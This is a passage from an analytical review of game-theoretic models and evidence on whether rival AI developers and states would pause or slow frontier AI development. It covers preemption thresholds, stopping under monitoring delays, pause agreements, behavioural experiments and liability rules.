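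*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can learn to reduce a technology's shared risks before using it. It finds that a lagging state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to its rival, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Models of firms that can watch and respond to each other show a similar progression. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms race when the hazard is low. At an intermediate hazard they may either race or hold back to let safety catch up, and at a high hazard racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that pauses alone benefits because its rival, which also wants to avoid disaster, then has a reason to slow down too. In the formula with q and k, the loss is completely shared but pausing lowers q. In their *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't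 restart, stopping and racing can both be equilibria if the firms have a moderate amount of trust.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the safety institutes several governments then set up. They concede that competition still dominates. Most of this evidence shows that people were worried, but it doesn't show that any government would give up a strategic advantage. Abraham and colleagues point to the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stressed national leadership in AI.

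After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Such support is easy to express and might not last if one of them saw a chance to win. But if it made each company even slightly less certain that the others would press ahead, the size of the shared catastrophe would begin to affect their decisions again.

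## Can rivals stop in time if they can watch each other?

When one of two rivals stops developing a dangerous technology, the danger ends only if the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which stopping is permanent, begins with two firms that advance at the same speed and observe each other perfectly. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the more advanced technology, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. If a disaster happens, both firms lose everything they would have earned afterwards.

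Advancing a little further raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of those profits at risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race can't go past a certain ceiling. Two firms that are level reach it when the percentage one firm would gain by advancing while the other stands still is no larger than the hazard rate.

If one firm has already stopped, the other stops when it reaches the ceiling. Its rival will never improve again, but the hazard already cancels the gain from advancing and would soon exceed it. If both firms are still advancing when they reach the ceiling, each knows that the other would see it stop and, for the same reason, stop at once. Stopping therefore brings safe profits from then on. Continuing is worth less, because the gain wouldn't justify the risk even if the rival stood still, and a rival that kept advancing would reduce the gain further. Both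 firms therefore stop.

The shared loss does not cancel out here as it does in Tan's model, because at the ceiling, a firm that holds back causes its rival to hold back as well. This reduces q, the chance that the rival goes ahead, to zero in the formula from the previous section.

### How far the race goes

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a contest for a prize. The prize grows at a rate β as a firm's technology advances, and the firm's share of it grows with its lead over its rival, at a rate that depends on γ. With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, a firm that is level with its rival gains 0.3 from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share, or 0.8 per unit of technology. One unit of technology is what a firm develops in one unit of time. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ of 0.4. Setting the gain equal to the hazard gives:

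ceiling = (1/0.4) × ln(0.8/λ₀)

The ceiling is about 3.5 if the hazard starts at 0.2 and about 1.7 if it starts at 0.4, so doubling the starting hazard roughly halves how far the firms can take the technology.

There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. Fudenberg and Koh call this the monopolist's stopping point, and they show that the leading technology always gets at least that far. The table adds the point at which the two firms would stop if they could sign a binding agreement, and the chance of disaster before each point:

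| Stopping point | Hazard starts at 0.2 | Hazard starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 1.0 (22%) | 0 (0%) |
| Floor | 1.9 (44%) | 0.9 (37%) |
| Ceiling | 3.5 (78%) | 1.7 (63%) |

The agreement stops the firms so much earlier because any share one firm gains, the other loses. Together they gain only 0.3 from advancing, not 0.8. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute for a starting hazard of 0.2, both firms stop at the ceiling. Without the shared danger they would never stop, but even with it they run a 78 percent risk of ruin.

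Stronger rivalry makes this worse, raising the ceiling from 3.5 to 4.7 when γ is 2 instead of 1. With perfect observation, neither firm has to trust the other to stop, but each still gains by getting ahead before then.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses business to the rival, which is still improving, and the danger continues.

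Their example is a market in which advancing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. With perfect observation, both firms would stop immediately. If the news takes a year to arrive on average, the possible outcomes are worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

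| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Its rival stops first, and it stops on finding out | 6.9 |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on finding out | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping first is worth much more than racing until disaster. It remains worth more until the average delay reaches 15 years, because even a small chance of ending a race this dangerous early is valuable. With longer delays, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may still stop. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would be seven years.

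With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first. This war of attrition is short if monitoring is fast. With an average delay of one month, the firm that stops second is better off by only about 0.5, while a month of joint racing leaves each firm worse off by about 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

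### What if the rival might never stop?

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop when stopping is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a "crazy" type of firm that keeps racing no matter what happens. A rational firm that stops may therefore give up its profits for nothing.

Two rational firms can still stop in either of two ways. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to choose, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. How much trust they need depends on how quickly news travels. The table uses the same market as before, and trust means the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational:

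| Average delay | Every equilibrium races to ruin | Stopping together and racing to ruin are both equilibria | Racing to ruin is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Trust below 6.9% | 6.9 to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7 to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11% | None | Above 11% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | None | Above 7.9% |

For two firms with 8 percent trust, better monitoring makes stopping harder before it makes it easier. If news of each other's actions takes four years to arrive, both can stop immediately. If it takes one or two years, they can't stop at all. If it takes six months, racing forever is again ruled out.

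This happens because waiting for proof is less dangerous when the proof comes quickly. A firm that expects its rival to stop today can either stop today too or keep racing until it sees that the rival has stopped. When proof takes four years, waiting for it is too dangerous. When it takes one year, waiting is the better choice, but if both firms wait, neither ever stops. When it takes six months, the rival would follow so quickly that a firm is willing to stop first without any proof.

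The chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly at high levels of trust. With a two-year delay and 50 percent trust, it is at most about 4 percent.

The trust levels in the table are low only because the technology is so dangerous. With a hazard of 0.2 a year and the two profit effects cut to a fifth of their size, the six-month threshold rises from about 8 percent to 19 percent. The reversal matters more than the exact figures, since it suggests that a government that can improve monitoring only slightly should check whether firms are already relying on an expected date for stopping together.

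Tan worries instead that verification could start a sprint at the end of a race, though it could keep rivals calm while neither is close to AGI. A lagging actor that sees its rival about to deploy might release an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. This can't happen in *Racing to Ruin*, because a firm that falls behind still earns something. The two models therefore differ on the final stage mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how bad it is to come second.

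### Pausing while safety catches up

The ceiling also holds only if stopping is permanent and completely safe. If firms could restart, a firm that stopped at the ceiling could no longer count on its rival staying stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could then race past the ceiling, but they could also stop earlier and enforce that stop by threatening to race again.

If the danger remained after the firms stopped, stopping would save them only from a further increase in the hazard. They would then compare their gain from advancing with

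λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is rising, and r is the discount rate. In the contest example this can never exceed 0.4, while the gain stays at 0.8, so the firms would never stop. Adding the same amount of danger at every level of technology would only prolong a race of this kind, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have less future profit to protect. This is a serious limitation if AI systems that are already in use can cause a catastrophe.

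*Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals with both problems. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to one and change it whenever they like. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g as safety research progresses, and technology is hazardous only when it is above that threshold. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Each firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

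Two firms level with the threshold can race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. The hazard may keep rising during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. Pacing therefore costs each firm 0.5 in growth, and is worth it if the effective hazard is higher than that:

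lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5

A firm that slows down alone loses more. Its own progress slows, but its rival's doesn't, so the cost is:

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α = 1.0

A firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone only if it is ahead, since otherwise its rival's technology determines the hazard. A leader at the threshold can stay safe until its rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, this brief period of safety is worth having even if the rival will race forever, so racing is no longer an equilibrium:

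| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms don't slow down immediately if they are too far above the threshold. Under the pacing plan, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous.

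In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is at the safety threshold, and the other is 0.1 behind and racing to catch up. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, but 0.3396 if it paces until the rival draws level and the race then resumes, so it prefers to race.

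If the rival would also start pacing once it had caught up, the leader would get about 0.370 by slowing down. It risks losing 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will pace too is above 17 percent. The two firms could therefore end up racing even though modest trust would be enough to stop them.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms sacrifice less growth. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises linearly with the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

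The cutoffs are higher in a fast-growing market. If racing made both firms' profits grow at a rate of 50 percent a year, and pacing halved that, the effective hazard would have to exceed 0.25 a year, or about a 22 percent chance of disaster each year, before pacing was worthwhile. Firms in a booming industry might therefore race at risks that would stop firms in a mature one. The model exaggerates this difference somewhat, because it assumes that profits can grow at the same rate forever.

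### Models that nobody outside can see

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not see how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the company deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a threat: if either discovers that the other has raced, it will race forever. A longer lag weakens the threat because a cheating firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. The table applies their formula to the same firms, with a constant hazard above the safety threshold:

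| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

If one unit of time is a year, the firms can tolerate a lag of about one month at a hazard of 0.6, and seven months at 0.9, in discovering each other's secret models. This assumes a discount rate of 300 percent a year, which is unrealistically high. Halving that rate raises the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 from seven months to about 17. The numbers matter less than the pattern that rivals need to discover each other's secret models sooner when the technology is less dangerous.

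Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium in this version of the model however long the lag is. The necessary tools may not exist yet. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI.

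### More firms

Both models have two firms, but the proof of the ceiling also works for more. If one firm stops at the ceiling, the others see it, and the same reasoning applies to each of them until the last one stops. In the contest example, extending the profit formula to more firms raises the ceiling from 3.5 with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.3 with five, because each firm has a smaller share of the market and so has more to gain from taking business from the others.

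Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger remains if even one firm never stops. If a firm thinks each of its four rivals has an 80 percent chance of stopping, and treats their decisions as independent, it can be only 41 percent sure that all four would stop.

Gan's racing model also shows that rivals may speed up when one laboratory holds back. If one laboratory slows down a little, each of the others becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but may also gain more from extra speed. With two laboratories, the other always slows down. With three or more, the others slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory would keep without winning it, and otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than 3 times that amount with three laboratories, 8 times with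 four, and 15 times with five.

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a single speed and sticks to it, so it can't threaten to race if another does. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that one company's pause will spread among five companies as easily as between two.

### Disputed dangers

Fudenberg and Koh assume that nobody knows when disaster will strike but everyone agrees on the hazard. In reality, AI developers disagree widely about it.

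Suppose that, in the contest example, one firm thinks the hazard starts at 0.4 and the other thinks it starts at 0.2. If the more worried firm stops at 1.7, its rival will carry on to about 2.7. The rival would have reached 3.5 in a race with an equally confident firm, so the stop still has some effect. But stopping no longer ends the danger, so the worried firm may decide not to stop at 1.7.

Pacing has a similar problem, because the firms need to agree on where the safety threshold is. If one firm thinks the threshold is further ahead than its rival does, it can believe it is pacing while the rival sees its behavior as cheating. Watching each other's technology more closely wouldn't settle that disagreement.

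### Unequal rivals and a shrinking response time

The firms in both models are equally capable of advancing. When rivals have unequal capabilities, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies whether a leading country and a follower could agree to pause together. The follower is six months behind, and most of its early progress comes from copying the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has up to a year to discover that the follower is secretly continuing and to restart its own programme.

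The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. Their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After two years, the follower would need less than six months.

Shorter response times require more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without getting caught in time. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. A 32 percent chance of catching it is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but maintaining that chance costs more as the available time shrinks:

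| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about month 19, when monitoring would cost each country more than that. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. The payoffs and costs are invented, so these aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. But the shrinking response time would still be a problem if the numbers were different. This problem is missing from Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which a firm that restarts after a pause is no faster than before.

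Agreement is even harder between more equal rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The necessary monitoring would then cost about 2.4 from the first day, so the rivals would not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If two countries have exactly the same capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. For instance, if a country needed a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, the agreement could last about a year.

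A very large shared danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The threat to restart deters cheating only if a country would carry it out. In the scenario on which Gan bases his model, a race between the two countries from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, if the leading country caught its rival cheating, it would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. By then the response time is already shrinking, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

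## Do people and companies behave as the models predict?

The models assume that actors can judge the value of waiting and foresee how their rivals will respond. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) reports that surveys suggested fewer than 30 percent of large corporations used real options theory. Managers might still learn from experience to invest at close to the best time. Economists have looked for evidence of this in laboratories, where they control the payoffs, and in industries where companies decide when to drill or build.

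### Learning to wait

*Learning to wait* (Oprea and colleagues, 2009) tests whether people without rivals wait to invest until a project is worth more than the break-even value. Each of 69 students in California made 80 investment decisions. A line on a screen showed the project's value, which moved randomly up or down five times a second. A student who clicked received the current value minus a known cost. Waiting was risky because the opportunity could vanish at any moment.

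The students were in four groups that differed in volatility, trend and the chance of losing the opportunity. The table compares what the students did with the best premium, which is how far the value should rise above the cost before a student invests. A premium of 50 percent is the same as an investment multiple of 1.5.

| Group | Best premium | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
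| Low | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 80% |

Students in every group invested too early at first, but most groups' average premiums moved towards the best premium with practice. The working paper reports that the medium groups were within 90 percent of the best premium by the end, but its own figures imply 75 to 79 percent. The high group's average matched the best premium, but that is misleading because its students' choices grew further apart. By the last 20 rounds, some were waiting much too long while others still invested too early.

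The students learned from their mistakes, usually raising their premium after investing too soon and lowering it after losing an opportunity. A company that drills hundreds of wells can learn the same way, but an actor that deploys a catastrophic system cannot try again. If AI developers behave as the students did at first, they will undervalue the option to wait and so invest too early, even without a rival.

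### Adding rivals

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008), the working paper for an article published in 2010, used almost the same task to test preemption when losses are private. The 72 students played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three. Each student had a secret cost between 50 and 80, and the first in the group to invest took the whole profit.

Students playing alone typically invested at a value of about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another, where waiting was worth more. With rivals, they invested at about 66 or 67 in both. The average cost was 65, so competition removed most of the premium over cost. It also removed the difference between the two versions, as the theory predicts. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time.

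Competition became fiercer with practice. By the fitted trend, the amount above cost that students demanded fell over the 25 rounds from about 7 points to 4 in one version, and from about 8 to 3 in the other. These students learned to wait less as they gained experience, whereas those in the first experiment had learned to wait longer.

The experiment supports the prediction that rivals push each other down towards break-even. But the software did not let anyone invest at a value below their own cost, and those who came second lost nothing, so the experiment could not show whether rivals would go below break-even, where all of Tan's suicide region lies.

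### A catastrophe that everyone shares

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people would act to prevent a shared loss. The experiment divided 400 students in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

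In some groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips, while in others they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. The loss was also uncertain in half the groups, ranging from €10 to €20. Before buying, the students suggested a target for their group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges were not binding.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Average number of chips | Students who bought fewer than they pledged |
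|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| The loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it was disastrous. The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone else buys a fair share, a student who buys nothing saves €6 but causes a loss of €15, so contributing is better and the game is a stag hunt.

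When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every chip returns, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because buying the chip benefits the group but loses the buyer money.

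By the same arithmetic, buying expensive chips would be worthwhile for each student if the range of possible thresholds were narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a later experiment, described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). Four groups in ten avoided catastrophe when the range was 145 to 155, but none did when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

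Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning partway through the game could help a group avoid catastrophe. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see what the others had contributed and respond. The threshold could initially be anywhere between $0 and $240. In some groups, a warning after five rounds narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, which increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent catastrophe. A warning that narrowed the range only to between $84 and $156 did not help.

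These experiments contradict the idea that people ignore a danger simply because everyone shares it. But they don't test the cancellation effect, since nobody could win a prize by triggering the catastrophe before someone else did. They more closely resemble Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, where firms stay level with a safety threshold. That model assumes firms know where the threshold is, and the experiments suggest that cooperation may depend heavily on that knowledge.

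The possible loss was also small. If it had been more than €95 instead of €15, each student would have had a reason to buy the expensive chips even with the widest range, as long as the others did too. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than losing €95, so the failure of the groups with an uncertain threshold doesn't show that AI developers must fail. But two groups failed even though they knew both the threshold and the loss, and in each of them a single student caused the catastrophe by breaking a pledge.

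### Oil wells and apartment buildings

Oil companies seem to value waiting about as much as the theory predicts. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) found that companies drilling in Texas responded to changes in the expected volatility of oil prices by about the right amount. Their behaviour fitted the volatility implied by the prices of financial options better than past volatility, which suggests that they were looking ahead. Kellogg also estimated that ignoring these changes would have been costly, so the companies had a good reason to respond to them.

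*Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) studied 1,214 apartment developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers were 13 percent less likely to start building, the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices.

Volatility could have this effect simply because developers dislike risk, so Bulan and colleagues checked whether competition changed the effect. Real options theory, unlike dislike of risk alone, predicts that volatility matters less to a developer who might lose out to a rival by waiting. For the 5 percent of apartments with the most potential competitors nearby, volatility specific to the local market had almost no effect on timing.

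This is the best field evidence here that competition destroys the value of waiting, but the researchers could not assign competitors at random, and neighbourhoods with many competitors may differ in other ways from those with few. The study also gives little evidence of how large the value of waiting was without competition. Bulan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Laura Quigg that the option to wait made up only about 6 percent of the value of undeveloped industrial land in Seattle.

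In both industries, losses are mostly private. A dry well does not ruin every other oil company, and a developer who stays out of a failed project doesn't have to pay for it. The evidence for waiting and for preemption is fairly good, but it comes from situations in which a company can avoid losses by not investing.

### What the largest AI companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their forecasts for the whole year rose quickly in the first half and then levelled off:

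| Company | October forecast | Change since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | up $20 billion | none |
| Google | $195–205 billion | up $20 billion | none |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | up at most $30 billion, from an estimate | down $5 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | low end up $20 billion, high end up $10 billion | low end up $5 billion |

The companies have an ordinary commercial reason to build. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Microsoft made the one cut in October, lowering its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, not because of danger.

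Investors are less sure that the spending will pay off. InternetUA reported in *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) that revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew by 48 percent, but Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its results. Alphabet's advertising growth had slowed while its spending plans stayed the same. The companies are also borrowing more to pay for data centres. A company might keep spending despite investors' doubts because it fears falling behind, or because it is more optimistic than its shareholders.

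None of this spending is deployment in Tan's sense, and companies have to order chips and buildings long before they need them. Capital spending therefore shows that companies expect to need a lot of computing power, but not how much risk they will take with it.

### Would they slow down if their rivals did?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*).

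Taken at face value, these answers describe a stag hunt, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma could give them too. In both games, Hassabis would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would also prefer to carry on while everyone else paused, so he might truthfully recommend a joint pause while planning to cheat. Asking whether Google DeepMind would stay paused if it could continue in secret would better separate the two cases.

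He also gave up nothing by giving that answer. In the experiments with an uncertain threshold, the average student pledged about 16 chips and bought about eight. When the threshold was certain, and keeping a pledge was in each student's own interest, almost everyone did so. Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei are therefore more believable if the companies are in a stag hunt, which is the point in question.

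Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier went further, and an open letter urged the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the critics are right, a company could support pacing without fearing catastrophe, because slower progress would help it keep its lead.

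Later events reveal little about which motive was stronger. In November, Amodei still rejected a complete stop. The October spending forecasts were almost the same as those in July, but this is weak evidence that the companies ignored the call. As in Gan's racing model, a laboratory can slow down without spending less by moving its chips to other work. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its computing power and whether that changed after September.

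### A release that waited two months

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability, giving access only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

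This looks like a use of the option to wait. The delay gave the selected organizations time to fix weaknesses in their software before the public could use such a model, and it gave Anthropic time to prepare safeguards. If Anthropic had been certain that a rival would immediately release an equally capable model and take the whole market, waiting two months would have made little commercial sense. So either it expected to keep its lead for a while, or it thought coming second would not cost it very much.

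The episode is still a poor test of whether the risk of shared ruin deters companies. Criminals who misuse a model to break into computers mostly harm outsiders, though the developer could also face lawsuits and lose customers' trust. A competitor that released nothing would avoid most of these losses, so they were closer to private and external losses than to shared ones. The restriction also applied only to release, so Anthropic could keep improving its models and learn from the selected users, much like a firm running a pilot.

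### Why fast spending does not confirm cancellation

Tan's model predicts that rivals will invest despite an expected loss, but companies may be investing because they don't expect a loss. In the worked case at V = 25, with I = 10, D = 100 and a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, a lone actor that deploys expects to lose 10. Changing any one of several assumptions is enough to make going ahead worthwhile:

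| Why the actor goes ahead | Expected profit | If every rival verifiably stopped |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks the risk is 1 percent, not 20 | 13.8 | It could still profit from deploying |
| It thinks the prize is 50, not 25 | 10 | It could still profit from deploying |
| It bears only a tenth of the loss, and outsiders bear the rest | 8 | It could still profit from deploying |
| It runs a small pilot to learn whether the system is safe | 7.9 | It would still run the pilot |
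| It expects its rival to deploy immediately | −10, compared with −20 if it waits | It would stop |

We cannot tell which of these explanations is right just from seeing that the actor went ahead, and more than one may be true of the same company. Another explanation is that people undervalue waiting, which led beginners in the laboratory to invest early even without a rival.

We would learn the most from seeing what a company does when its rivals verifiably stop. If it still deployed the system it had been racing to release, fear of being second was not its only reason. If it stopped too, competition had been driving it, but not necessarily through the cancellation effect, because competition also makes companies hurry when losses are private. A company with a profitable system might then use the pause to wait for better news about safety.

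To isolate cancellation, one would need to see how a company responds to the size of a shared loss while a rival is still about to deploy. Suppose new research showed that a failure would be ten times worse, without changing its probability, the value of success or who would bear the loss. This would raise the preemption threshold in a race with private losses, but would not change it under Tan's assumptions. A company's own records could provide similar evidence if they showed that it expected to lose by deploying but deployed anyway because a rival was days away from doing so.

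Real events rarely change only one of these things. An accident, for example, usually teaches people about both the probability and the size of a catastrophe. Experimenters could separate them by giving two players a prize for moving first and a loss that falls on both if the first move fails. They would need to let the players move at an expected loss, which the software in *Preemption Games* did not allow, and vary the size of the loss and how quickly the second player could respond. If Tan is right, a larger loss should make no difference when the response is instant, but should make the players wait when the delay between moves is longer.

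## Which changes in who pays or who gains would make waiting worthwhile?

In Tan's race, an actor that waits faces the same ruin as one that deploys, and also gives up the prize. Tan proposes that a regulator could change this by making the deployer pay if its system fails, or the rivals could do so by agreeing to give part of the prize to whoever comes second.

### Charging the deployer for a failure

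Suppose that an actor whose system fails must pay a liability on top of its own loss. Its rival doesn't pay, so the liability doesn't cancel out when an actor compares going first with going second. In a winner-take-all race, the preemption threshold becomes:

V = (I + (1 − π) × liability) / π

With the figures from the worked case (I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100), the thresholds are:

| Liability | If the rival is about to deploy | If the rival will never deploy |
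|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 | 87.5 |

A liability of D raises racing rivals' threshold to the original break-even value, and a liability of 2D raises it to the social planner's threshold of 62.5. Tan calls this the double liability rule. If a catastrophe would also cost outsiders 1,000, the liability would have to be 1,200.

Setting liability at 2D moves the suicide region up without narrowing it, because the liability also raises the deployer's own break-even value, to 87.5. Tan says instead that 2D eliminates the region. At V = 70, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so the rivals still race at an expected loss. The leader's loss now includes an expected payment of 40 to someone else. Excluding that transfer, the two rivals together gain 6 from deployment, so the planner would approve.

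Under this rule, an actor with no imminent rival would wait too long. It would hold back between 62.5 and 87.5, even though deployment would be worthwhile for the two actors together. A liability of 100 is enough for that actor. In general, the right liability is (1 + q)D, where q is the chance that the rival deploys if the actor waits. A regulator would therefore need to know how each side expects the other to behave.

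Paying the money to the rival would avoid this difficulty. If a failed deployer owed its rival 100, the full amount the rival had lost, an actor that did not deploy would expect to lose nothing, whether or not the other did. The threshold for deploying would then be 62.5 with or without an imminent rival.

Even 2D does not include the option value of waiting, which doubled the planner's threshold to 125 in the earlier example. It would take a liability of 450 to make racing rivals wait that long.

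### Who can pay, and who can collect?

A liability deters a deployer only as far as the deployer expects to pay it. If a company has only 30 that a court could seize, a liability of 200 has the same effect as one of 30, and the preemption threshold is only 20. Guerreiro and colleagues model this problem by capping a developer's payments at its sales revenue. Under that cap, charging for actual harm does not produce the best outcome, even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Insurance could raise the cap, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

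A catastrophe may also leave no court to order the payment and nobody to receive it. If only half of all catastrophes leave a working legal system, a liability of 200 deters no more than a liability of 100 that is always enforced. If only one in ten does, the liability must be 2,000 to deter as much as 200 would if always enforced, and if none does, no amount is enough.

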